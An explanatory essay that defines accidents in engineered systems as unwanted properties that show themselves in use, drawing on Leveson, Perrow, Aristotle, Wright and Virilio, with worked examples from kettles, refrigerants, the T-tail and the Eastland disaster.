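# Accidents as Unwanted Properties of Engineered Systems

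## What engineers mean by function, failure, hazard and accident

Makers build an electric kettle to heat a litre or two of water quickly, pour without dripping and switch itself off at the boil. It also has other properties. It weighs a couple of kilograms when full, and it stands on a worktop with a cord that a small child may be able to reach. Its wall gets hot, it draws more current than most things in the kitchen, and it rattles as it heats. The water stays hot enough to scald for a good while after the kettle switches off. The rattle bothers hardly anyone and lets people in the next room hear that the tea is coming, but the scalding water puts people in hospital.

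Safety engineering deals with harm from the things people build. Engineers build a thing to perform a function, but it always has other properties that nobody asked for. One way of thinking about safety starts from these properties and defines an accident as what happens when one of them, unwanted and often unexpected or missing from the specification, appears in use. No engineering standard defines "accident" in exactly these terms. The wording combines several similar published definitions, which depend on a few terms that engineers use more strictly than people do in everyday speech.

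### Function, specification and component failure

The *designed function* of a system is what its makers built it to do. The kettle's designed function is to boil water and then switch off. The *specification* is the statement, written or implied, of what the system must and must not do. Some of the kettle's specification is on paper, including its volume, boiling time and supply voltage. The rest is what any buyer takes for granted, such as that the water will not taste of plastic and that the metal case will never become live.

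Much of safety work concerns what a system must not do. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) separates requirements, which come from the system's purpose, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of meeting them. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and keeping toxins away from bystanders is a constraint on how it may do so. Constraints can conflict with the system's function and with one another. Automatic train doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped in line with a platform, but they must open anywhere if passengers have to escape. Engineers therefore have to decide when each rule takes priority.

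A *component failure* occurs when a part stops doing what its designers meant it to do. In most electric kettles, steam from the boiling water passes down a channel to a small piece of bonded metal, which bends as it warms and opens the circuit. If the switch contacts weld together, a component has failed, and the kettle keeps boiling because the circuit stays closed. The kettle may also keep boiling if somebody leaves the lid up, because the steam escapes into the room and the metal never gets hot enough to bend. No component has failed in that case, since the switch behaved as it should at the temperature it reached.

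"Failure" is a strict term because it is tied to the specification. For Leveson, a part fails when it does not perform its intended function, which is whatever its requirements specify for the conditions its designers assumed. She gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, since nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. She notes that where nobody has stated or assumed any requirement, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. A machine can therefore do something terrible without failing if no requirement, stated or assumed, ruled it out.

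### Loss, hazard and emergent property

A *loss* is harm that the people concerned want to avoid. With the kettle, it might be a scalded arm or a ruined worktop. In a later lecture, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson counts death and injury, property damage, pollution, the loss of a mission, and harm to a business, such as a late product launch or a damaged reputation. The engineering glossary *Definitions and Terminology* ends its own list with any other loss that regulators or stakeholders consider harmful. What counts as a loss therefore depends partly on whom the engineers consult, and the analysis may miss losses that matter to a group they forget to consult.

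A *hazard* is a system state that, in unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss. A full kettle that has just boiled is in such a state if its cord hangs over the edge of the worktop. Most days somebody puts the kettle back and nobody is hurt, but if a toddler pulls the cord, the same state leads to a burn. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* describes a hazard as necessary but not sufficient for an accident. Its example is a pavement delivery robot that drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. A collision of that kind requires both conditions, but they often occur together without causing one.

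Engineers use the separate word "hazard" because it lets them focus on the system's state, which they can control, rather than on the unfavourable conditions that may or may not occur. A kettle designer, for example, cannot control toddlers but can shorten the cord.

Taken literally, this definition of a hazard is too broad, because nearly any state of a powerful machine leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. *Definitions and Terminology* points out that a definition along these lines would make the routine flight of an airliner a hazard, because an airliner can fly into a storm. The glossary therefore excludes states that follow inevitably from operating the system as intended, and keeps the word for whatever substantially raises the risk. In the kettle example, the dangling cord still counts as a hazard, but ordinary boiling does not. This makes the term more precise, but boiling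 water scalds just as badly when it is the intended product, and a danger that comes with the designed function is easy to overlook once it is classed as normal operation.

An *emergent property* is a property of a whole system that none of its parts has alone. A kettle's ability to switch off at the boil is an example. It depends on how the water, lid, steam channel and switch are arranged, and an open lid is enough to disrupt that arrangement. The heating element, the lid and the piece of bonded metal cannot switch the kettle off on their own, since the metal only bends when warm.

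Safety is emergent in the same way. Whether a length of cord is safe depends on the depth of the worktop, the weight of the kettle and who lives in the house. Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson (2000) apply the idea to patients in *To Err is Human*, a report on medical error in American hospitals. They write that safety comes from the way people, devices and departments interact, rather than from any one of them. Software is perhaps the purest case. According to *Safety*, a program cannot be unsafe by itself and can contribute to harm only through something outside it, such as the vehicle it accelerates or the physician who acts on the radiation dose it suggests.

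### Two definitions of accident

Engineers and social scientists define "accident" differently. In her lecture, Leveson defines it as "any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss". Her book's definition is nearly the same: an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Neither definition mentions failure, so under either one a person can be hurt by accident while every part of the machine works correctly.

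The lecture also extends the definition to intentional harm, so that it covers security as well as safety. Since a saboteur plans the explosion, the word "unplanned" fits only if it means unplanned by the people who build and run the system. The definition in *Safety* uses "undesired or unplanned", where Leveson's uses "and". With "or", an event that a company foresaw and tolerated can still be an accident, such as a regular discharge into a river that its managers know about and regret. Under Leveson's definition, that discharge is a harm but not an accident.

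The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some accidents are inevitable, based his definition of an accident on the system rather than the harm. Kohn and colleagues, in a chapter that draws heavily on his work, describe an accident as an event involving "damage to a defined system that disrupts the ongoing or future output". According to a university *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow divided a system into four levels. In a nuclear power station, a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit, the secondary cooling circuit is a subsystem, and the station is the system. Perrow called a disruption an incident if it stayed within a part or a unit, and an accident if it reached a subsystem or the whole system. The nuclear industry files roughly 3,000 event reports a year, according to the review, and Perrow estimated that nine in ten described incidents.

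In the example of the toddler and the kettle, the child pulls the cord, the kettle tips, and the water burns the child's arm. Somebody uses the kettle again that evening. This is an accident under Leveson's definition because nobody wanted or planned it and it caused an injury, but not under Perrow's, because the system is undamaged and still produces hot water.

The same thing can happen at industrial scale. Suppose an unforeseen quirk in a chemical plant's pipework vents toxic gas over the neighbouring street, making people ill without damaging the plant or interrupting production. Perrow counted bystanders among four groups of victims, along with operators, users and future generations. He found harm to future generations especially troubling because they bear the burden and get none of the benefit. But he placed bystanders outside the system, so he treated their injuries as a consequence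 of an accident, not as enough to make an event an accident. He also excluded "run-of-the-mill pollution" because it is part of normal operation.

*To Err is Human* describes a heart operation in which an anaesthetist started an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, and found a little later that the drug had been flowing freely into the patient. The team dealt with the overdose and the patient recovered. Kohn and colleagues call the breakdown in drug delivery an accident because the system for giving drugs had stopped working as it should. Leveson's definition requires a loss, and the patient and the hospital might disagree about whether an overdose that did no lasting harm counts as one.

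Whether an injury counts as an accident under Perrow's definition depends heavily on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The scalded child's injury would count if the system were the household and its output a peaceful evening. But covering all such injuries this way means always putting the injured person inside the boundary, which makes the definition more or less the same as Leveson's. Perrow wanted to understand how trouble spreads through an organisation that runs a dangerous plant, and disruption is the right thing to study for that purpose. Leveson's definition is better suited to harm from a machine's further properties, because those properties can hurt people while the machine performs its function as intended.

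### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

This is also why engineers keep safety apart from reliability, a word that outsiders often take to mean the same thing. *Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. If T is the time at which it first fails, its reliability up to time t is

R(t) = P(T > t),

the chance that the first failure comes later than t. Manufacturers often quote the mean time between failures instead. *Safety*, for Leveson, is the absence of accidents. The first idea refers to the specification and the second to losses, and there is no guarantee that the people who wrote the specification thought of every loss.

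Leveson's example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that consistently meets its production targets while releasing toxic material into the surroundings, occasionally or even continually. A kettle can be unreliable but safe if its overheating cut-out trips at far too low a temperature. It leaves the water lukewarm half the time, but it is very unlikely to burn anyone. Engineers sometimes design for a milder form of this in fail-safe systems, which respond to a fault by entering a state that may be useless but hurts nobody. People can also be unreliable and safe. Leveson mentions operators who prevented an accident by ignoring the prescribed procedure, which was wrong for the situation.

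Making a system more reliable sometimes makes it less safe. Thicker walls make a tank of pressurized flammable gas burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the explosion is worse. Whether the thicker tank is safer depends on both how often it bursts and how much damage each burst does. The old definition of risk in *Definitions and Terminology*, which goes back to a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre, combines the two. Risk is the expected value of harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and adding up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thin-walled tanks burst twice in a thousand years of service and each burst does one unit of damage. The expected harm is 2 × 1 = 2 units. If thicker walls halve the number of bursts but triple the damage from each, the expected harm is 1 × 3 = 3 units. The tank is then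 50% more dangerous, even though it is twice as reliable by the count of bursts.

According to *Safety*, a better answer for the same tank may be to keep the thinner walls and add a valve that lets gas out before the pressure climbs too far. The valve's reliability still matters because the valve has to open to keep the tank out of a hazardous state.

Such additions can interfere with what the system is meant to do. A nuclear weapon must detonate when ordered but never by accident. The surest way to prevent an accidental detonation is not to build the weapon, and Leveson observes that the most effective safeguards also make a weapon less likely to detonate when ordered.

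## Two senses of accident: a property a thing need not have, and a harmful event

Leveson and Perrow disagree about which events count as accidents, but both use the word for events. Philosophers have long also used it for a property that a thing need not have. A red kettle's redness is an accident in this older sense, because the kettle would still be a kettle if it were painted blue. Such accidents need not be harmful, and most don't matter to safety engineers. But describing an accident as an unwanted property that appears in use draws on both meanings.

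### Aristotle's accident

The older sense comes from Aristotle. His *Topics*, a fourth-century BC handbook on arguing, defines an accident as a property that the same thing may have or lack. Sitting is an accident of Socrates, who can stand up and still be Socrates. A thing's essence, by contrast, is what makes it the thing it is and what its definition states.

Philosophers now distinguish accidental from essential properties in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Essential vs. Accidental Properties*. In the modal sense, a property is accidental if the thing has it but could have lacked it. In the "whatness" sense, a property is accidental if it does not help to answer what the thing is. The two definitions usually give the same result, but not always. For example, Socrates could not have lacked the property of being identical with himself, so it is essential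 to him in the modal sense, but it is accidental in the "whatness" sense because it does not help to explain what he is.

Neither test requires harm, and Aristotle's examples include good luck. In the *Metaphysics*, a man digs a hole for a plant and finds treasure. The find is an accident because digging a hole does not always or usually turn up treasure. Another man reaches the island of Aegina by accident, because a storm blew him off course or pirates captured him. Both examples are events, so the word already covered events as well as properties in Aristotle's Greek.

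Aristotle came closest to the concerns of safety engineering when he wrote about houses. He observed that a builder does not produce all the attributes that come into being with a house, because they are innumerable, and that the finished house may please some people and hurt others. He took this as a reason not to investigate, though a modern engineer would draw the opposite conclusion. Architecture, he wrote, does not consider whether the residents will have a painful life in the house, since each craft looks only to its proper end. He also thought that a science of the accidental was impossible, because science deals with what happens always or for the most part, and accidental things, such as a cold spell in the hottest weeks of summer, are exceptions.

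Insurers have since shown that this argument fails for many rare events. An insurer with a million policies can predict roughly how many houses will burn down this year, though nobody can say which ones.

The computer scientist Fred Brooks used "accident" in Aristotle's sense in his essay "No Silver Bullet" (1986). He divided the difficulties of writing software into essential ones, which come from the nature of software, and accidental ones, which come from the tools and methods of the time. A clumsy programming language is an accidental difficulty, even if it slows programmers down every day and never causes a crash.

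### Functions and side effects

Aristotle's distinction does not depend on what a thing is for. A kettle's scratch and its automatic switch are both accidental in the modal sense because the kettle could lack either, even though its makers added the switch for a purpose.

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a test for purposes in his article "Functions" (1973). His best-known case is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Pumping is its function, while the sound is something it does by accident. According to Wright, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

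- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping meets both conditions. Animals have hearts today because hearts pumped blood in their ancestors, and blood moves because the heart is there. The sound meets only the second condition, since thumping does not explain why animals have hearts. The sound is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but that does not make it a function, because the doctor's use of it does not explain why people have hearts. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, credits Wright's article with redirecting the whole debate and describes much of the later literature as a refinement of its idea.

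The test also works on manufactured objects. An incandescent bulb gives light, but most of the energy it uses leaves as heat. People install the bulb for its light and would buy a cooler one just as readily. The heat is therefore an accident in Wright's sense, even though every such bulb gets hot. An accident of this kind can be completely regular, unlike finding the treasure in Aristotle's example.

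The distinction is harder to apply when a side effect becomes the reason for keeping an object. Suppose a family replaces its ceiling bulbs with LEDs but keeps one old bulb to warm a box of chicks. The bulb is now there because it gives heat, and its light is a side effect. Under Wright's test, the function of the same bulb has changed from lighting the room to warming the box.

The puzzle largely disappears if one asks separately why the bulb exists and why the family still has it. Its designed function is still to give light, but the family now uses it for heating. The difference matters for safety because the makers chose the glass and fitting for use on a ceiling, and the bulb now hangs over a box of dry straw.

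People can also come to depend on a side effect without realising it. Incandescent traffic signals melted the snow off their lenses. When road authorities in snowy places switched to LEDs to save electricity, snow sometimes covered the signals because the new lamps gave off too little heat to clear it. Nobody had kept the old lamps because they melted snow, so the melting, though useful, was an accident by Wright's test.

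Some effects meet Wright's two conditions without being functions. In 1976, the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the example of a scientist who notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine. Before he can mend it, the escaping gas knocks him out. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there. Both conditions hold, yet nobody would call releasing chlorine the function of the break. For manufactured things, a fairly simple fix is to require that somebody put the thing there, or kept it, for the sake of the effect. This fix does not work for hearts, because nobody put them in place.

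Other philosophers define function without referring to history. Andrew Rubner, in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, defines an item's function as the typical way items of its type contribute to something a larger system can do, such as survive. He still requires a theory of function to separate functions from accidents. His definition classes the heart's thumping as an accident, as expected, because thumping is typical of hearts but does nothing to keep the animal alive.

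### Virilio's shipwreck

Under Wright's test, harmful effects are by-products, but the French theorist Paul Virilio gave them the same standing as the function. "The invention of the boat was the invention of shipwrecks," he said in *Pure War*, a book of conversations with the critic Sylvère Lotringer first published in 1983. He also paired the locomotive with the derailment, and the highway with three hundred cars colliding in five minutes.

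Virilio wrote in aphorisms more than in arguments. But the conversations, together with a 1986 essay, *The Museum of Accidents*, contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Each technology makes possible a kind of accident that could not have happened before. There were no derailments before there were rails.
2. Anyone who acquires the technology therefore acquires that danger too.
3. The danger belongs to the technology as much as its useful function does.
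4. The accident is therefore necessary, and nobody understands the technology without studying it.

The last step reverses Aristotle. Virilio summarised classical philosophy as holding that substance (the thing itself, which bears the properties) is necessary and the accident is relative and contingent, and he believed the two were now changing places. He also rejected Aristotle's view that there can be no science of accidents, because engineers can use simulators to study disasters that have not happened yet. He wrote the essay for the opening of a science museum in Paris, a few weeks after the space shuttle Challenger broke up during launch, and wanted museums to exhibit failures as well as triumphs. In 2002 he staged such an exhibition at the Fondation Cartier in Paris.

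The first premise is true almost by definition, and the second follows from it if "danger" means only that the accident is possible. The argument breaks down at the fourth step, because a necessary possibility is not a necessary occurrence. Let S stand for "there are ships" and W for "there is a shipwreck", and let □ mean "necessarily" and ◇ mean "possibly". The premises support the first of these statements, but the conclusion needs the second:

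□(S → ◇W)

□(S → W)

The first statement does not entail the second, since ships could always be capable of sinking without any ever doing so. Virilio's account of Challenger fits the first, weaker statement better. He blamed the disaster on complacency at NASA, the American space agency, and on its absurdly low estimate of the risk, which suggests that a more careful agency might have avoided it.

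The historian Zachary Loeb, in Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck*, reads Virilio more charitably. On his reading, Virilio did not think that every plane would crash, only that some would. Probability theory gives this some support. If each voyage has the same independent probability p of ending in a wreck, the probability of at least one wreck in n voyages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that p, the probability of a wreck on a single voyage, is one in 10,000. A single voyage is then very safe, but the probability of at least one wreck is about 10% over a thousand voyages and nearly 100% over 100,000. This is probably the best argument for using the word "necessary".

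But people can change p. If better charts and hulls cut it to one in ten million, the chance of a wreck over the same 100,000 voyages is only about 1%. If the risk keeps falling fast enough, a wreck may never become likely. For example, if a fleet has a 1% chance of a wreck in its first year and that chance halves every year, the chance that it ever loses a ship is less than 2%.

Virilio's thesis is equally true of all these fleets, so it cannot be used to predict an accident rate. It would have been just as true of cars throughout the decades when deaths per mile driven fell. Virilio did sometimes use figures. In a later text also titled *The Museum of Accidents*, Virilio (2006) cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re in which man-made disasters accounted for 70% of the damage, and he treats this as proof that industrial societies have created major risks. The man-made share of damage cannot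 show that, because it also rises in a year with few floods and storms. Nor does it measure the danger of any particular voyage or flight.

Virilio knew that engineers could make accidents rarer. In an interview that Mark Featherstone quotes in *Speed and Violence*, he described how accidents multiplied on Europe's early railways until engineers introduced the block system. This divides a line into sections and normally admits only one train to each at a time. The trains were as capable of colliding as before, but the signals kept them apart. Virilio wrongly dated the block system to a meeting of engineers in Brussels in 1880; British railways were using it decades earlier. He also said the Titanic disaster led to the invention of the SOS signal, but the ship's own operators sent it. The sinking did lead to rules requiring many ships to keep a radio watch day and night.

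The thesis is easier to defend as advice about where to look. Loeb argues that people can recognise that an accident may happen without treating it as inevitable, and that they cannot prevent a crash they refuse to consider possible. He mentions the year 2000 problem, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would malfunction at the turn of the century. He thinks people now remember it as a joke because programmers and officials took it seriously and dealt with it in time.

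Virilio's advice to look for the accident peculiar to a technology would be most useful for new technologies, but it is also hardest to follow for them. The shipwreck is easy to identify as the accident of the ship because ships have been sinking for thousands of years. Loeb concedes that computers and the internet have no single equivalent of the plane crash, and his candidates range from hacking to discrimination by algorithms. Virilio's formula offers little help in deciding which of them to investigate.

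The philosopher Yuk Hui examines the source of the chance in Virilio's accidents. In *Algorithmic Catastrophe*, Hui writes that Aristotle conflated two meanings of accident, a predicate of a substance and a contingent event, and that Virilio saw technological catastrophe as the full realisation of this double meaning. Hui thinks it is also necessary to separate two kinds of contingency. One concerns the laws of nature, which the French philosopher Émile Boutroux held to be contingent. The other arises in what Hui calls "second nature", the mixture of natural and technical systems that people build to escape chance. His example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors.

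Hui then extends the idea to algorithms. Aristotle had two words for chance: *tuché*, or luck, for matters in which somebody could have had a purpose, and *automaton*, for things that come about by themselves. Hui claims that today's automation produces a new form of *tuché*. He points to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices on American markets plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and to a design principle of Amazon's cloud computing service, "everything fails".

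The flash crash extends Virilio's picture. A shipwreck can involve just one ship, but the crash arose among many traders and trading programs, and no single invention explains it. Amazon's principle is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because engineers who expect every server to fail eventually can design the service to keep running when one does, and customers then don't notice most such failures.

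### How a property can show itself as an event

Describing an accident as a property makes sense once one distinguishes a disposition from the event in which it shows itself. Without that distinction, the description may seem mistaken, because a shipwreck happens at a particular time and place, whereas a property such as weight or colour does not happen at all.

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. As a first approximation, a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C when it would do M if C occurred. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands in the cupboard, and it breaks when somebody drops it. The fragility is a property of the glass, the breaking is an event, and the drop supplies the conditions.

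Similarly, the kettle described earlier has a long cord that makes it liable to tip over when somebody pulls on it, and it had that disposition in the shop. The toddler's scald is the event in which the disposition shows itself. Describing an accident as an unwanted property showing itself therefore still treats it as an event, but one that reveals something already true of the design. A long record without accidents may be weak evidence about the design if the relevant conditions have not yet arisen, as with a fragile glass that nobody has dropped in thirty years.

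This also helps show what is right in Virilio. The inventors of the ship made something disposed to sink when enough water gets in, but their invention alone did not make any ship sink, since that also takes a rock or a storm.

His point is consistent with Aristotle, who also used "accident" for what belongs to a thing in virtue of itself without being part of its essence. Aristotle's example is that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, which is true of every triangle but is not part of what a triangle is. An ordinary steel ship's disposition to sink when flooded looks similar. It follows from the way a steel hull floats, by keeping water out, but it is not part of the definition of a ship. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, the disposition may be essential to such a ship in the modal sense and accidental in the whatness sense. The length of a kettle's cord is accidental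 in both senses.

A glass packed in thick padding does not break when somebody drops it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the padding *masks* the fragility. Many safety devices mask dangerous dispositions in the same way. A guard over a circular saw leaves the blade as sharp as before, and the saw can take off a finger once somebody removes the guard to clear a jam.

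## Unwanted, unexpected, undefined and bundled: four conditions told apart

People describing an accident often make several complaints at once. After a kettle scalds a toddler, a parent may object that nobody wants a cord that long, that the designers didn't foresee the danger, and that the safety standard doesn't cover cords. These complaints are about what people want, what the designers predicted and what the specification covers. The parent may add that every other kettle in the shop is just as bad, which is a complaint about the alternatives. Any of the four can be true while the others are false.

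To state the four conditions exactly, let D be a design and E the conditions in which people use it, including the users, the surroundings and the number of copies in service. P(D,E) is the set of properties the design has in those conditions, including dispositions that have not yet manifested. The set depends on E as well as D, because the same cord may be dangerous in one house but not in another.

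A property in this set may meet any of three conditions:

- It is *unwanted* if the people affected by it would rather the design did not have it, or would if they knew about it.
- It is *unexpected* if the designers did not predict it when they settled the design.
- It is *undefined* if the specification neither requires nor forbids it.

The words "if they knew about it" matter because a gas can harm people who have never heard of it. An accident is still an event in which an unwanted property appears in use, but the property must differ from the designed function. It need not be unexpected or undefined.

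### Eight combinations

Three yes-or-no conditions give 2³ = 8 combinations, and every one of them occurs.

| Unwanted? | Unexpected? | Undefined? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The first chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants destroy ozone high in the atmosphere |
| Yes | Yes | No (forbidden) | The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twists itself apart in the wind in 1940 |
| Yes | No | Yes | A new house shades the neighbours' garden in a town with no rules about light |
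| Yes | No | No (required) | A lorry's reversing alarm is loud enough to wake the street |
| No | Yes | Yes | The demilitarized zone between North and South Korea becomes a refuge for wildlife |
| No | Yes | No (required) | A prototype bicycle meets a weight limit that its engineers expected to miss |
| No | No | Yes | A light bulb gets hot enough to bake a cake in a toy oven |
| No | No | No (required) | A kettle boils water |

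The bridge, the Korean border zone and the toy oven come from a list of unintended consequences that Walsh, Dong and Tumer (2019) collected from earlier literature in *Towards a Theory for Unintended Consequences in Engineering Design*. The oven is on the list because regulators, who judged bulbs by the light they gave, later banned inefficient ones, removing the toy's source of heat.

The table shows that the conditions are logically independent, since knowing whether any two hold does not settle whether the third does. They still tend to occur together. Designers can hardly write a clause about an effect they have never imagined, so unexpected properties are usually undefined too. The exceptions come from general clauses, such as a rule that a kettle's metal case must never become live, which covers faults that nobody foresaw. Similarly, anyone who orders a bridge assumes it will stand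 up in the wind.

Some properties escape prediction because a small change in conditions alters how a system behaves. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with the equation

dx/dt = x(a − x).

Suppose x is the size of a population. If a is 0.1, any population that starts above zero eventually settles at 0.1. If a new policy reduces a to 0, the population shrinks towards zero. An engineer who had only seen the system with a at 0.1 might well expect the population to settle above zero again after such a small change.

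### Bundled properties

Whether designers can remove an unwanted property depends on what else they could build. Let A be the set of designs available at a given time. A function r and an unwanted property u are *bundled* in conditions E if, for every design D in A,

r ∈ P(D,E) ⟹ u ∈ P(D,E),

so that every available design with the function also has the unwanted property. At least one design in A must have r, or else every defect imaginable would be bundled with perpetual motion.

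A single design that has r without u separates the two. So once people have some way of performing a function, new designs can break its bundles but cannot create any. A new bundle can form when people lose a design, for instance because a factory closes or a government bans the only harmless version. A bundle is much weaker than the necessity Virilio claimed for the shipwreck, because it holds only for the designs people have at the time.

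The answer also depends on how much r includes. A block of ice can perform the function "cools food". Far fewer designs can perform the function "cools food in a small, cheap cabinet that needs no deliveries and cannot poison the family", and the fewer designs there are, the more likely it is that they all share some defect.

### Refrigerants from 1920 to 2026

In a household refrigerator, a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the cabinet, then releases that heat outside when the vapour is compressed and condenses. The fluid has to boil at a low temperature, and in the 1920s most of the fluids used were poisonous or flammable. A leak of sulphur dioxide or ammonia usually meant clearing the building, according to the critical review *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013). Such leaks seldom killed anyone, but leaks of methyl chloride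 often did. Companies that sold ice made sure customers knew about the danger.

Carbon dioxide was an exception. Ships carried it in their cold stores from about 1890, and its promoters recommended it to hotels and hospitals as safer than ammonia. But it works only at high pressure, which requires strong, heavy machinery. That made it a poor fit for small domestic refrigerators, so for them cooling and danger were more or less bundled.

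Late in 1928, General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley and a small team to find a refrigerant that was not flammable, toxic or corrosive. Other chemists had ruled out fluorine compounds because so many are toxic. Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne knew of a theory that fluorine becomes harmless when bonded tightly enough, and within three days they had chosen chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as the best candidates. Within months they had shown that these gases met the requirements. This new knowledge made home refrigeration possible without a toxic or flammable refrigerant.

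CFCs are safe indoors because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and over the years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can repeat the cycle and destroy up to 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Because CFCs were also cheap and apparently harmless, manufacturers did little to prevent leaks, and technicians released them into the air whenever they serviced a machine.

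In 1971 James Lovelock found CFCs in every air sample he took over the Atlantic. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger to ozone in 1974, though they did not foresee that the worst loss would come first over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict the gases in the Montreal Protocol. The effect of CFCs on ozone therefore changed rows in the table, though the gases stayed the same. At first it was unwanted, unexpected and undefined. After 1974 refrigerator designers could expect it, and under the treaty specifications ruled it out.

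It is less clear whether ozone loss was ever bundled with safe domestic cooling. Midgley's research notes already listed HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant that later replaced the main CFC in cars and refrigerators. A design that spared the ozone layer was therefore available almost from the start if "available" means known to chemists, but not until about 1990 if it means on sale. Midgley's team had no reason to prefer HFC-134a because they did not know about the harm to ozone.

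HFC-134a is a strong greenhouse gas, with 1,430 times the warming effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced had the same defect and was worse, with a figure of 10,900. Switching to HFC-134a cut the warming from each kilogram by about 87%, but the rest was still too much once governments began to worry about the climate. Car makers then moved to HFO-1234yf, which warms the planet very little because it breaks down in the air within days.

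Unlike CFCs, which did harm because they lasted, HFO-1234yf causes trouble by breaking down. One product is trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which has no known way of degrading in water. HFC-134a also produces some TFA, but HFO-1234yf turns into it almost completely.

In 2013, the critical review reported assessments that TFA from the emissions of the time posed no risk to life in lakes and rivers. Concern has grown since then. A University of Bristol announcement of July 2026, Environmental News Network's *Replacement ‘Climate-Friendly’ Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising Forever Chemical Pollution in Europe*, links the new refrigerant to the growing pollution. Spektrum der Wissenschaft's *PFAS* reports that the European Chemicals Agency has rated TFA as harmful to reproduction since June 2026. According to Blue Frog Scientific's *ECHA Recommends New Hazard Classifications for TFA & its Inorganic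 Salts*, this rating is a recommendation that the agency's risk committee has passed to the European Commission. TFA is also difficult for waterworks to deal with, according to Atwater's (2026) report from North Carolina, *The chemicals that keep us cool leave something behind*.

Some solutions do more than swap one harm for another, as the history of CFCs in spray cans shows. After the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, many makers switched to hydrocarbon propellants, which are flammable. Reported accidents with aerosols still fell by about a quarter relative to sales, from an average of one for every 606,000 cans sold in the first decade after the ban to one for every 832,000 between 2001 and 2010. Other makers sold deodorant as a stick or a roll-on, which needs no propellant. By the review's estimate, harmless changes like this, which needed no substitute chemical, replaced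 about 85% of the use of ozone-depleting substances. In most uses, then, people had wanted something that a CFC happened to provide but that could be provided in other ways.

### Unanticipated and unintended consequences

The sociologist Robert Merton's essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936) is the classic treatment of why deliberate action so often has results that nobody foresaw. It deals with laws and policies more than machines. Merton's reasons include ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want a result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow. He warned readers not to assume that an unforeseen consequence is a bad one. His subject was therefore what this section calls the unexpected, which may or may not also be unwanted.

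Later writers often replaced his "unanticipated" with "unintended", as though the two words meant the same thing. Walsh and colleagues separate them again. A drug's known side effect is unintended, since nobody takes the drug to get it, but the prescribing doctor anticipates it.

Walsh and colleagues define an unintended consequence as "the difference between intended and actual system behavior", judged from the standpoint of the designers or policymakers. If I is the set of intended behaviours and B the set of actual ones, the natural reading of this definition is B \ I, everything the system does that its makers did not intend. The opposite difference, I \ B, contains whatever the system should do but doesn't, which engineers already call "failure". They want to draw attention to what happens while a system is working normally. In their main example, Facebook in Myanmar, people used the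 platform to connect and share information, as the company intended, but false stories about the Rohingya minority also spread there and led to violence.

Walsh and colleagues then divide unintended consequences into three groups:

- Designers do not anticipate some of them, because people have limited time, knowledge and capacity to think things through.
- Designers anticipate others and ignore them. One member of a team may give a warning, for example, and the rest dismiss it.
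- Designers anticipate the remainder and manage them, by weighing them against the benefits and taking precautions.

The T-tail is an example of a managed consequence. An aircraft with a T-tail carries its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, on top of the fin. This has several advantages, but if the nose rises too far, turbulent air from the main wing can engulf the tailplane. The control surfaces that should push the nose down then lose most of their force, and the aircraft may stay in this *deep stall* until it hits the ground. In 1963 a prototype of the BAC One-Eleven airliner crashed this way during a test flight in England, killing all seven people on board. Engineers know about this risk and still choose the T-tail, but airliners that have one now commonly include a device that pushes the control column forward before the wing stalls.

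The lifeboats on their list had a worse outcome. After the Titanic sank in 1912 with too few boats, Congress passed a law requiring more of them. The owners of the Eastland, an excursion steamer on the Great Lakes, added boats and rafts to its upper decks, and in July 1915 it rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The mechanics are simple. Adding a mass m at a height h above the centre of gravity of a ship of mass M raises that centre by

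mh / (M + m).

In an invented example, placing 15 tonnes of boats 10 metres above the centre of gravity of a 2,000-tonne ship raises that centre by about 7 centimetres. Most ships would tolerate this, but one with almost no stability margin might not. The Eastland had listed alarmingly several times before 1915, so the boats were probably only the last addition to an old stability problem.

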